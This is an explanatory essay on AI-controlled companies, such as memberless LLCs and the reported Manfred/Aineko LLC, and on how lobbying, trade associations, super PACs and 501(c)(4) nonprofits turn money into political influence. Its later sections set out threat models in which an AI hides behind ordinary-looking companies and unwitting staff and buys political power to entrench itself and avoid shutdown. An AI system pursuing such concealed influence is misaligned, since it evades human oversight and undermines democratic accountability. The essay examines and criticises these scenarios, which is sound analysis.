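# Lobbying and political spending by AI-controlled companies: what the money could buy and which rules would reveal it

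## AI-controlled companies and political money: the background

An AI-controlled company is a legal entity in which an AI system makes the decisions and answers to no human, even if a person signs on the company's behalf. Such a company might sell cloud storage at a profit, for example, and the AI system could spend some of that profit on politics by hiring a lobbyist or paying for advertisements that urge people to vote against a candidate. An ordinary American company may lawfully do both. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on independent expenditures by corporations, meaning money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any candidate or party.

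That case concerned companies run by people. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), then a law professor at UCLA, applied the ruling to companies controlled by algorithms. He reasoned that an algorithm that controls a company can exercise the company's rights, including the rights to own property, make contracts, speak freely and spend money on political campaigns. This was part of his wider argument that such companies would make AI more dangerous.

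Developers of AI such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not AI-controlled companies. People run them, and people decide what they spend in Washington.

### Owners, signatories and nobody

Three arrangements can look much the same from outside. In one, an AI system does most of a company's work under a human owner who can overrule it. Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a vendor's own walkthrough, shows how little the owner may have to do. The founder supplied a Social Security number, a driver's licence and a selfie to Plaid, an identity-checking service. Claude, Anthropic's model, then filed the formation papers with Delaware and applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a tax number, without further prompts from the founder. The company is not AI-controlled, because the founder still owns it and can redirect or close it. If it gives money to a campaign, a human has given that money.

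In another arrangement, a person signs the filings and contracts but decides nothing. The signatory might be an employee on a retainer, or someone who lent their name years ago and has not thought about it since. The company is AI-controlled even though every form on file names a human.

The third possibility is a company with no human owner, officer or signatory. Legal scholars have written more about it than about the other two, although it sounds the most exotic.

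### The company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, originated the argument that American law already permits a company that no person owns or controls. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern 2014) first explains how software could handle its own money. Trading software had long moved large sums, but always through accounts in the name of a person or firm. Bitcoin requires no bank or identity check, so a program can take payment for its services and pay its own bills. Bayern gave two modest examples, a program that stores backup copies of customers' data and a network of vending machines whose software pays people to restock them. He also thought it plausible that someone would build such a business and then give up control of it, either for the technical challenge or because customers wanted a service that took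 no profit.

A program that holds bitcoins still cannot sign a lease or sue in its own name. To solve this, Bayern proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, are not liable for its debts and govern it largely through a private contract called the operating agreement. In his scheme, one person forms an LLC as its only member, has it adopt an operating agreement that requires it to act as a piece of software determines, and transfers to it the machines and intellectual property the software depends on. The person then withdraws. The company now has no members, but the agreement still requires it to follow the software's output.

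The arrangement works only if the LLC can continue after its founder withdraws and leaves it without members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the act also lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Bayern concluded that the rule is only a default, so the founder can extend the period or remove the rule. Some states explicitly let the operating agreement set the period. New York allows a memberless LLC 180 days "or such other period" as its operating agreement provides, and the Nevada Revised Statutes contain a similar rule (*NRS 86.491*).

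A memberless LLC would need only one state to permit it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is organised governs its internal arrangements, and other states respect the result, so the LLC could own property, open a bank account and hire lawyers elsewhere. Its software would not need to be very clever either. Bayern's later essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), suggested that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer to answer any lawsuit. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, worked through variants for German, Swiss and British law.

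Bayern's claim was narrower than LoPucki's. It covered basic legal capacities, such as making contracts, owning property, suing and being sued, and he expressly set constitutional rights aside. So even if he is right that software can control a company, the company's right to spend on elections needs a separate argument.

### Would a court accept it?

The main critic of the scheme is Matthew Scherer, who set out his objections in a series of blog posts and then in an article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). By Bayern's account, Scherer argued first that a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". He also pointed out that the statutes provide for management by members or by managers, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her", which he took as a sign that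 legislators expected human beings to be in ultimate control. His broader objection was that courts would find it absurd for a company to answer to nobody, and would refuse to read the statutes as permitting it.

Bayern's argument about the statutory text is the stronger one. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same law sets out when a company without members may continue. The model act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so the term "member-managed" cannot rule anything out. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has members and sets no default limit on how long it may go without them. Companies have also long managed other companies, regardless of the pronouns the statutes use.

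Scherer's side looks stronger on the purpose of these rules than Bayern allows. Bayern's own example of an innocent memberless company is a family LLC whose last parent has died and whose children have thirty days to decide whether to take over. Nevada's rule suits the same situation. The company avoids dissolution if the last member's representative agrees to continue it and a new member joins, or if anyone else joins in time. These rules are meant to cover a gap between owners. Technical.ly likewise gives the death of all the partners as the standard case, and adds that the legislators probably did not have AI in mind. A judge who reads "such other period" with that purpose in mind might well be reluctant to allow an unlimited period.

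Bayern replies that the question would never reach a judge in such a simple form. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who the owner is and sue. He asks what wrong they have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. These are good questions about a private lawsuit, but they carry less weight against a state government, which Bayern accepts may itself move to dissolve a company. A company that spends on elections is more likely to face a state than a neighbour. He adds, correctly, that a dissolved company can survive for years while someone settles its affairs, but it is hard to see how campaign advertising would count as settling them.

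Sources also disagree about whether an AI can lawfully control a corporation. According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, present law requires a corporation's managers to be natural persons and lets other legal persons manage only non-corporate firms such as LLCs. LoPucki thinks algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries. Under both positions, an LLC remains a possible vehicle for AI control.

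The outcome of this dispute may matter less than its length suggests, because a company can have members who exercise no real control. Two LLCs can each be the other's only member. An operating agreement can require near-unanimity among so many scattered members that they will never manage to act. Bayern observes that someone could more simply name a member falsely, and outsiders would have trouble finding out because operating agreements are private. If the courts sided with Scherer, AI-controlled companies would probably move towards using human signatories.

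The same examples make it hard to say exactly which companies the definition covers. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, asked whether a memberless LLC really differs from one with thousands of members who may act only unanimously. He also doubted that a sole owner's formal power to rewrite the agreement matters much. He seems to go too far on the second point. As he explains in his longer essay of the same year, an owner with that power can take the company's gains at any time, so the software's freedom depends on the owner's continued cooperation. The company therefore still answers to its owner, even if the owner rarely checks on it.

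### Manfred and Aineko LLC

The first apparent real example of the companies this literature describes came in May 2026, when an AI agent called Manfred reportedly formed its own company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on a technology vendor's blog, describes the agent applying to the IRS for an employer identification number (a company's US tax number), opening an insured business bank account for the LLC and setting up a cryptocurrency wallet. Manfred was to begin trading cryptocurrency by the end of the month.

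The claim comes from the agent's makers. Justice Conder, a developer, built ClawBank, the platform behind Manfred, through Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio. He qualified the claim, saying that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had done this before. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* repeats the story with "purportedly" and "allegedly" but doesn't confirm it. A filing with the state of Ohio could show at most that the company exists, not that the agent, rather than Conder, decided to create it.

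There is also some reason to think a human is responsible for the company. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would have to answer for a broken contract or an injury. The report is unconfirmed and the source is weak, but if it is right, Manfred's case is closer to that of the founder who had Claude file the papers than to Bayern's memberless company. Even if the report is wrong, the person who runs the platform can presumably stop the agent or change its instructions. The form-filling attracted attention, but it is the part of the story that matters least to who controls the company.

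None of this is a documented case of an AI-controlled company spending money on politics. Manfred's announced business was trading, Bayern's examples are storage, vending machines and a house, and LoPucki's statement about campaign money is an inference from *Citizens United*. However, a lack of recorded cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred. LoPucki complains that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the companies they charter. A donation from an AI-controlled company with a human signatory would look like any other company's donation.

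### Why an AI system might want influence, and how long it might keep it

An AI system without political ambitions can still find politics useful, because any company does better under some laws than others. A vending-machine network gains from a lower sales tax, for example, and a storage service from cheaper electricity. Writers on AI safety call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring money and avoiding shutdown, tend to be useful for very different goals. A memberless LLC would have an unusually direct stake in legislation. Bayern acknowledges that a legislature can repeal the statutes such an LLC depends on, so a system that needs its company to pursue its goal has a reason to care who sits in the legislature. The LLC also has no members waiting for a share of the profits. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*,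 notes that property law normally works by tracing assets to an owner, and that this is harder when a self-governing AI supports itself financially.

This reasoning shows that influence would be useful to a system, but it doesn't show that a given system would seek it. Bayern's scheme works for software as simple as an automated escrow agent, which holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive and has no concept of lobbying. Even a capable system might judge lobbying a poor use of funds, or have goals that rule it out.

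If a company did spend, it might obtain access, influence or durable influence. Access is the chance to make a case to an official in person. A lobbyist who gets the storage company half an hour with a state senator has obtained access, though the senator may do nothing afterwards. Influence means that the official acts differently as a result, for instance by adding an exemption to a bill. Durable influence persists after the spending stops. If the bill passes, for example, the exemption stays in the statute until a later legislature removes it. An appointment or an established relationship with an official can also outlast the spending.

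The distinction matters more for an AI-controlled company than for most others, because the authorities may dissolve it if they discover that an AI controls it. The company's access would then end, but the exemption would remain law, and other companies would by then be relying on it.

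## How a company turns money into political influence

A company that wants an exemption in a bill has four lawful ways to spend money on getting it. It can pay lobbyists to argue its case to officials, join a trade association that lobbies for the whole industry, pay for election advertising, or give to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation that may spend money on politics within limits and usually doesn't have to name its donors. Federal law doesn't limit how much an American company may spend in any of these four ways, but it forbids companies from giving their own money to candidates for federal office. Much of the American campaign finance system developed in response to that ban.

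### Lobbying

A company that lobbies pays people who understand how a legislature or agency works and whose calls officials return. It can employ its own lobbyists, hire an outside firm, or do both, as many large companies do. An outside firm suits a company concerned with a single bill, because the contract can end after the vote.

Much of lobbying is reading. Suppose a tax bill would raise the price of the servers that a storage company buys. The company's lobbyist would see the bill on the committee's calendar, work out what it would cost the company and find out which staff were writing it. The lobbyist would ask those staff for a meeting and bring a page or two on the bill's effects, preferably broken down by the committee members' home districts. If the meeting went well, the lobbyist might offer the text of an exemption. Congressional offices have few staff for the number of subjects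 they cover, so a ready-made paragraph saves them time, though they can change it or ignore it. The lobbyist would also need a committee member willing to propose the exemption and, ideally, other companies willing to support it in public. If the bill passed, the lobbyist would turn to the agency that writes the detailed regulations.

An AI system in charge of a company could do much of this work itself, since tracking bills, estimating costs and drafting amendments all involve text and numbers. It would have more trouble getting meetings with officials, because that depends on knowing people. This is one reason lobbying firms hire former officials. Cheri Bustos, who discussed the lobbying industry's prospects on Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), represented an Illinois district in the House and is now a partner at Mercury Public Affairs. People also move from lobbying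 into government, as Susie Wiles did when she became White House chief of staff after working for the lobbying firm Ballard Partners. Federal law requires former senators to wait two years before lobbying Congress and former House members to wait one year, but in the meantime they may advise other people who lobby.

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes lobbying, so the law regulates how lobbyists behave but does not limit how much they spend. Bribery law forbids trading money for an official act. House and Senate rules bar lobbyists from giving members most gifts. Lobbyists must file quarterly reports on their clients and fees, and a company cannot deduct the cost of lobbying Congress from its taxable income.

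Companies and other organisations spent more on federal lobbying in 2025 than in any earlier year. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, put the total at about $5.3 billion, while OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted a little over $5 billion. The Hilltop (2026), Howard University's student newspaper, reports both totals and notes that both organisations found the largest annual rise since quarterly reports began. OpenSecrets' figure for 2024 was $4.4 billion, then a record (Scholtens, *Federal lobbying set new record in 2024*).

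Changes in federal policy seem to explain much of the rise. Bloomberg Government found 42% more filings on trade than the year before and 20% more on tax. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* argues that because policy is erratic, every company needs to watch Washington, whether to avoid a tariff, get a subsidy or adjust a regulation. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, Brian Pomper, who helps lead the lobbying practice at the law firm Akin, says that chief executives began calling about trade themselves. An AI system running a business that imports servers would pay the same tariffs and have the same reason to call a lobbyist.

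Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter item that relays Bloomberg's figures. Nvidia, the chip maker, spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 budget. These sums are small for companies of this size. Meta's 2025 lobbying cost less than 0.02% of its 2024 revenue, which was over $160 billion.

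Nearly 15,800 organisations reported federal lobbying in 2025, spending an average of about $320,000 each. Most spent less than that, because a few very large budgets pull the average up. A profitable storage company with a few hundred customers could probably afford a lobbying firm while Congress considers one bill, though the lobbying might not achieve anything.

### Trade associations

Trade associations are nonprofits that companies or professionals join and fund together. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from every kind of business, spent $19.8 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, more than Amazon spent in the whole year. The National Association of Realtors, which draws its members from one industry, came next with $16.2 million, according to an OpenSecrets analysis carried by KION, a Californian television station.

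A member pays yearly dues, which usually rise with its revenue. A small firm may pay a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, while the biggest members of the richest associations pay millions. In return, members share the association's lobbyists, lawyers and researchers. When a bill threatens the whole industry, the association may ask members for extra money and run an advertising and lobbying campaign in its own name. Pooling money this way helps an industry sustain heavy spending over many years. The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space* reports that drug and health products companies spent $105.4 million on lobbying in that same quarter and have outspent every other industry in all but one quarter since 2010. That total includes what the companies spent individually.

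Membership also lets a company make its case under a better-known name. A senator's staff may never have heard of the storage company, but they will have heard of the Chamber and have some idea how many local businesses belong to it. Many associations set their positions in policy committees of members' representatives. A company that sends a well-prepared representative and offers to write the first draft can get its own concern into a position paper issued in the name of thousands of businesses.

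An association can only push hard for what most of its members want, and it tends to stay quiet on questions that divide them. If the storage company wants lower electricity prices for all data centres, an association of data-centre operators is a good way to lobby for them. But the association is unlikely to help it win an exemption that would give it an advantage over its competitors, because they sit on the same committee.

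Associations also go to court, which few small companies could afford to do alone. The Chamber filed two friend-of-the-court briefs in a Supreme Court case, decided in June 2026, about what political parties may spend. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, lists both briefs on its case page, *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al*.

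A respected organisation's name can lose some of its value. The Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* describes the Chamber as out of favour with parts of the Republican Party. Senator Tom Cotton accused it of siding with progressive causes, and the chairman of a House committee sent it written questions about donations from a progressive foundation. The Chamber gave $50,000 towards Donald Trump's second inauguration, twice what it gave in 2017.

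An AI-controlled company would need a person to attend a trade association's committee meetings, but that person could be an employee or consultant who believed they were doing an ordinary job. The association has much less reason to ask who makes an applicant's decisions than to check that the applicant belongs to the industry and pays its dues.

### Election spending: the ban and the rulings around it

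Corporations may not give money to candidates for federal office. Congress imposed the ban in 1907 with the Tillman Act, after investigators found that insurance companies had put money into Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign. No later court ruling has removed it.

Despite the ban on corporate donations to candidates, a company can set up a corporate PAC, a political committee whose running costs the company pays. The committee must fund its donations with voluntary gifts from people such as managers and shareholders, and it may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have such committees and Nvidia does not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). An AI-controlled company would get little from a PAC because it would have few or no managers or shareholders to ask for gifts.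 It also could not legally give its employees money to donate, because federal law makes it a crime to use straw donors, people who give someone else's money under their own names.

The FEC treats an LLC as a corporation if it has chosen to be taxed as one, and it treats a gift from most other LLCs as a gift from their members. Bayern's memberless LLC would have no members to attribute a gift to, so it probably could not lawfully give to a federal candidate under either rule. More than half the states, however, let companies give to candidates for state office, though most of those states limit the amount.

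The ban also doesn't cover donations to the committee that pays for a president's inauguration. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their executives, along with other industries, gave to Trump's second inauguration after he dropped the custom of limiting the size of gifts. The gifts were lawful, but the Center, an advocacy group that wants *Citizens United* overturned, calls the fundraising an invitation to bribery.

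*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) drew the distinction between contributions and independent spending that later cases rely on. Congress had limited both what a person could give to a candidate, at $1,000 per election, and what a person could spend independently of one. The Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits and struck down the limits on independent spending. It reasoned that spending limits directly reduce the amount of speech, since almost every way of reaching a large audience costs money. It found that contribution limits restrict speech less, because donors can still say anything, and that large gifts carry a risk that the candidate will do something in return. Companies still could not spend on federal campaigns, because the Court left in place a separate statute that prohibited it.

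In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down two of that statute's bans by five votes to four. One forbade corporations to use their general funds for advertisements that urged a vote for or against a candidate. The other barred them from paying for most broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries.

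Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion in Citizens United v. FEC (2010) held that political speech does not lose its protection just because the speaker is a corporation. In 1990 the Court had allowed a ban on corporate campaign spending, reasoning that wealth built up through the corporate form could distort elections. Kennedy rejected that reasoning, arguing that it would also let Congress silence newspapers, most of which belong to corporations. He also found that a corporate PAC was no substitute for the company's own speech, because a PAC is a separate organisation with its own paperwork and money.

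The remaining argument for the ban was that it prevented corruption. Kennedy held that independent spending does not corrupt, because the spender and the candidate have not arranged anything, and that influence over officials or access to them is not corruption in itself. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought this view of corruption too narrow, because a candidate knows who paid for the advertisements and can be grateful without any prior arrangement. Stevens seems right about how politicians behave, but under the majority's reasoning, gratitude does not justify a ban.

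In practice, a company could now use its own money to buy an advertisement asking people to vote against a senator. It still could not give any money to the senator's opponent or plan the advertisement with the opponent's campaign.

Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington created the super PAC with its decision in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow.org wanted to collect money from individuals and spend all of it on independent expenditures, but the law capped each person's gifts to such a group at $5,000 a year. The judges struck down the cap, reasoning that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. The case concerned only individual donors, but the FEC extended the result to corporations and unions in an advisory opinion that July.

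A company could give any sum to a super PAC, which would choose the races, design the campaign and put its own name at the end of the advertisements. Many companies prefer this to buying attack advertisements themselves, because their customers might notice.

The Supreme Court issued the latest ruling, *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al.* (*NRSC*), on 30 June 2026. The case concerned limits Congress had set since the 1970s on what a political party could spend in consultation with its own candidates. In 2026 the limit was between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate, and between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. Two Republican committees challenged the limits in 2022, together with JD Vance, then running for the Senate, and Steve Chabot, then a congressman. By the time the case reached the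 Supreme Court, the government agreed with the challengers, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the law.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, held that the government may limit campaign money only to prevent exchanges of money for official acts, or the appearance of such exchanges. Defenders of the limits argued that a donor who had reached the limit for a candidate could give to the party instead, and the party could then pay the candidate's bills. Kavanaugh replied that the law already deals with this by limiting contributions, counting money that a donor directs through a party to a candidate as a contribution to that candidate, and requiring parties to disclose what they receive and spend. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office and that no evidence of corruption had emerged in those states.

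Justice Elena Kagan's dissent is more persuasive on how fundraising works. An individual may give a candidate $7,000 across a primary and a general election. The same donor can write one cheque for $551,300 to a joint committee, which divides it among the candidate, the national party and fifty state parties. Most state parties quickly pass their share to the national party. With the limits gone, the national party can use that money to pay the candidate's bills. In the example before the Court, a campaign made an advertisement by itself and sent the party the invoice.

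*NRSC* gave companies almost nothing directly. A company may not give to a national party or a candidate, and a footnote to the opinion leaves the limits on coordination by outside groups in place. If the storage company planned its advertisements with a campaign, the law would still count the cost as a contribution, which the 1907 ban forbids. The ruling benefited individuals with half a million dollars to give, including the executives of large companies. An AI-controlled company has no such executives, so the ruling if anything puts it at a disadvantage to a company run by people. According to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, the limits on individual gifts to candidates and parties also remain.

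Kavanaugh's reasoning matters more to companies than the result does. He wrote that Congress may not restrict campaign money in order to reduce influence, access or gratitude, which are what a company hopes to get from lawful spending. CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* places the case in a series of decisions since 2010 that each removed a limit. Kagan hinted in her dissent that the rule against coordination by outside groups might also be struck down. If it were, a company could get around the ban on corporate gifts to candidates by paying a campaign's bills and calling the payments its own spending.

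### What a super PAC buys

A super PAC spends most of its money reaching voters. Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose donors are mostly AI executives and investors, promised broadcast, cable and streaming advertisements, direct mail and text messages in its primary campaigns, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A super PAC cannot give money to a candidate, but it can pay for most of what the candidate would have spent that money on.

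Spending varies widely from race to race. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings, puts the total at $37.3 million across 50 races, or about $746,000 a race. More than a third of that went to two races: $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress, and $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The other 48 races averaged about $500,000 each.

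A race becomes much more expensive when a rival group spends money on the other side. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. A company that hopes to make a difference with half a million dollars would do better in a primary that other spenders have overlooked, if it can find one.

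A single company can also fund its own super PAC. The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta announced $20 million for one in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, both for state elections. The $65 million total is about two and a half times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

### 501(c)(4) nonprofits

A super PAC's public reports list the companies that give to it, while a company's gift to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit usually stays private.

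Under tax rules, a 501(c)(4) group must work primarily for social welfare, which does not include campaigning for or against candidates. Tax lawyers commonly take this to mean that a group may spend somewhat less than half its budget on elections. The IRS has never set a percentage, and Congress has for years barred it from writing a new rule. The exact share matters less because a group may lobby without limit on matters related to its purpose, and advertisements about issues generally do not count as campaigning.

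A nonprofit can run an issue advertisement that names a candidate and criticises their record on AI. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, if the group avoids phrases such as "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject", it need only report its total income to the IRS once a year. The list of phrases goes back to a footnote in *Buckley*. NOTUS simplifies a little, since broadcasts that name a candidate shortly before an election bring further reporting duties, and the IRS looks at more than the wording. A viewer may still see no difference between an issue advertisement that attacks a candidate in October and a campaign advertisement that asks voters to defeat them.

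A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC. The gift counts toward the limit on the nonprofit's election spending, and the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, but generally not the people and companies that funded it. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog, complained about a pair of groups that supported Joe Biden. It alleged that the super PAC, Future Forward, had reported receiving $3.4 million from its related nonprofit, while the nonprofit had reported giving it $15.3 million. The allegation comes from a political opponent, and accounting differences might explain part of the gap. Neither group's report identified the original donors.

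Super PACs can also pass money to nonprofits. The super PAC Leading the Future had given its own nonprofit, Build American AI, $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Build American AI then spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on online advertisements that asked people to help American industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details. Transformer found that this was apparently the main way the group built its list of at least 500,000 claimed supporters, at a cost of roughly a dollar each. Such a list is useful in lobbying because an official who would ignore a company may pay more attention to a group that can send ten thousand emails from the official's district, even if the senders only filled in a form.

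### A network that combines the forms

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, shows how donors can combine several kinds of organisation. By Citation Needed's count, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $50 million between them. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

The lead super PAC collects most of the money and passes it to affiliates that spend it. In the second quarter of 2026, it transferred $10 million each to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). American Mission had raised only $250,000 from other donors by Citation Needed's count, but it spent $16.3 million. In that count, affiliates made all of the network's independent expenditures.

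The split lets the same donors appeal to each party's voters in terms those voters like. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One Think Big advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having fought Donald Trump's MAGA movement. In Texas, an advertisement promoted Chris Gober, a Republican whom the network also backed, as a "MAGA warrior". Many of the network's advertisements do not mention AI and instead discuss subjects such as immigration or the economy. The Los Angeles Times describes this as a deliberate method that worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. The network hopes that the winning candidates will remember who paid for the advertisements.

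The nonprofit Build American AI does political work that isn't tied to a particular election race. When it began, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the super PAC would put tens of millions into the midterm elections, while the nonprofit would advertise for the industry's legislative programme in Congress and the states, above all for federal rules in place of state ones. By August 2026 the nonprofit had about $50 million in cash. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that it had announced a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and set up another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who agreed with it.

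These organisations are formally separate, but the same small circle of people staffs them. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced many of them to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Zac Moffatt, who runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, co-founded the firm. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was one of its vice presidents, and another former executive, Josh Arnold, became a registered lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI has also sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, which could help the super PACs decide whom to support. None of this is unlawful in itself, because the rule against coordination concerns candidates and parties and does not stop a super PAC, a nonprofit and a donor's lobbyist from working together.

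Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC about the network's payments in May 2026. According to the Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), Think Big and American Mission each reported paying nearly all their money to a single new company, which would hide who finally received it. These claims remain allegations.

Even the total is hard to determine from outside. Fox News reported that Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, while Citation Needed counted $80.8 million in receipts by the super PACs. The larger figure may include pledges, or donations to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

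Public First, which favours stricter regulation, arranges the same legal forms differently. It is built around a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, with three affiliated super PACs, one of them for Republican races. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in April and that Anthropic, which gave $20 million, was its only disclosed donor. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put its receipts at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge notes that Anthropic gave money on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Such a condition keeps the donor's own money out of campaigns, but it may free other donors' money for them, because the nonprofit needs less of that money for research and issue advertising.

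Most companies, whether controlled by people or by AI, could not afford to build a network on this scale. Campaign Legal Center estimates that AI developers, their executives and their investors together gave over $180 million to such groups before the 2026 midterms. Joining a network is much cheaper. Perplexity, an AI search company, is among Leading the Future's donors, and the smallest corporate gift in Citation Needed's list is $100,000. A company that gives that much benefits from consultants, committees and voter lists that others have already paid for, but the largest donors probably have more say over which candidates the network supports.

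## Four views of the danger

A company with $100,000 can join a political network that other donors have already built. Whether it matters that an AI system sent the money depends on what the money can buy, and people disagree about this. Some expect an AI to buy power cheaply. Others doubt that political money buys much, especially for a spender the public would detest. Some AI researchers worry less about hidden AI spenders than about ordinary firms that hand their decisions to AI and lobby openly. Delaware's secretary of state and the head of a legal technology company argue that AI-run companies become controllable once the law recognises them.

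### Buying power cheaply

The boldest claim comes from *Unethical Research* (2016), by Federico Pistono, then an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Computer security specialists publish possible attacks so that defenders can prepare for them, and the paper does the same for an AI that someone builds to do harm.

They cite a book by Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, for the claim that 0.05% of Americans can consistently get laws passed against the will of the majority. If so few people can steer Congress, they reason, a hostile AI would seek control of the House and Senate through lobbying, which would take "a fraction" of the time and energy of other methods. Favourable laws would increase its influence, which would make the next law easier to get.

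They also expect the AI to hide. Force attracts attention, so they think an AI would use it only if everything else failed. It would do better to imitate a normal company or group of companies, and to employ people who do their part of the work without knowing who directs the whole operation. This is the most believable part of the argument, since few employees of a large firm could say who decided its strategy.

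The claim about Congress is harder to accept. Lessig's main point was that candidates depend on the few people who fund their campaigns. That doesn't mean those funders want the same things, or that a newcomer could replace them. The AI networks Leading the Future and Public First, for example, took opposite sides over Alex Bores in his 2026 primary. Controlling the House would also be much harder than getting the storage company's exemption, because it would take the votes of 218 members on one question after another. Pistono and Yampolskiy don't estimate what that would cost, so readers can't check their claim of "a fraction".

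A company normally pursues profit for its shareholders, but Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, explains that an AI in charge of one could pursue any goal that someone can write into a program, whether a religion, an economic doctrine or something absurd. The company could build up money for that goal by investing over a long period. Yampolskiy calculates that $1 million invested for 150 years, at the returns of the past century, would grow to $1.6 trillion. His figure implies a return of about 10% a year and ignores inflation. With inflation at 3%, the fortune would be worth about $19 billion in today's money, still several times what all organisations together spend on federal lobbying in a year.

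He then expects the company to turn its wealth into political power. It might press for lower minimum wages, oppose a universal basic income or back politicians who would appoint its chosen judges. But he wrongly says that *Citizens United* lets corporations make unrestricted donations to politicians. The ruling left the 1907 ban on such donations in place. His mistake makes the route from wealth to power look too direct, because a company's election spending has to persuade voters, who may not respond.

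LoPucki offers the most careful version of this view. He argues that people might launch such companies for their own reasons, so the danger doesn't depend on an AI that wants to rule. Someone near death, for example, could leave a fortune to an algorithm with instructions to promote their political opinions or a cause too unpopular for any charity to take on. Political spending would then be the company's purpose from the start.

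He also explains why a program would do better with a company than with an invented human identity. Inventing a person is fraud, and someone might discover it. A company gives the program a lawful identity, and nobody finds it odd when a company sends a different representative to each meeting.

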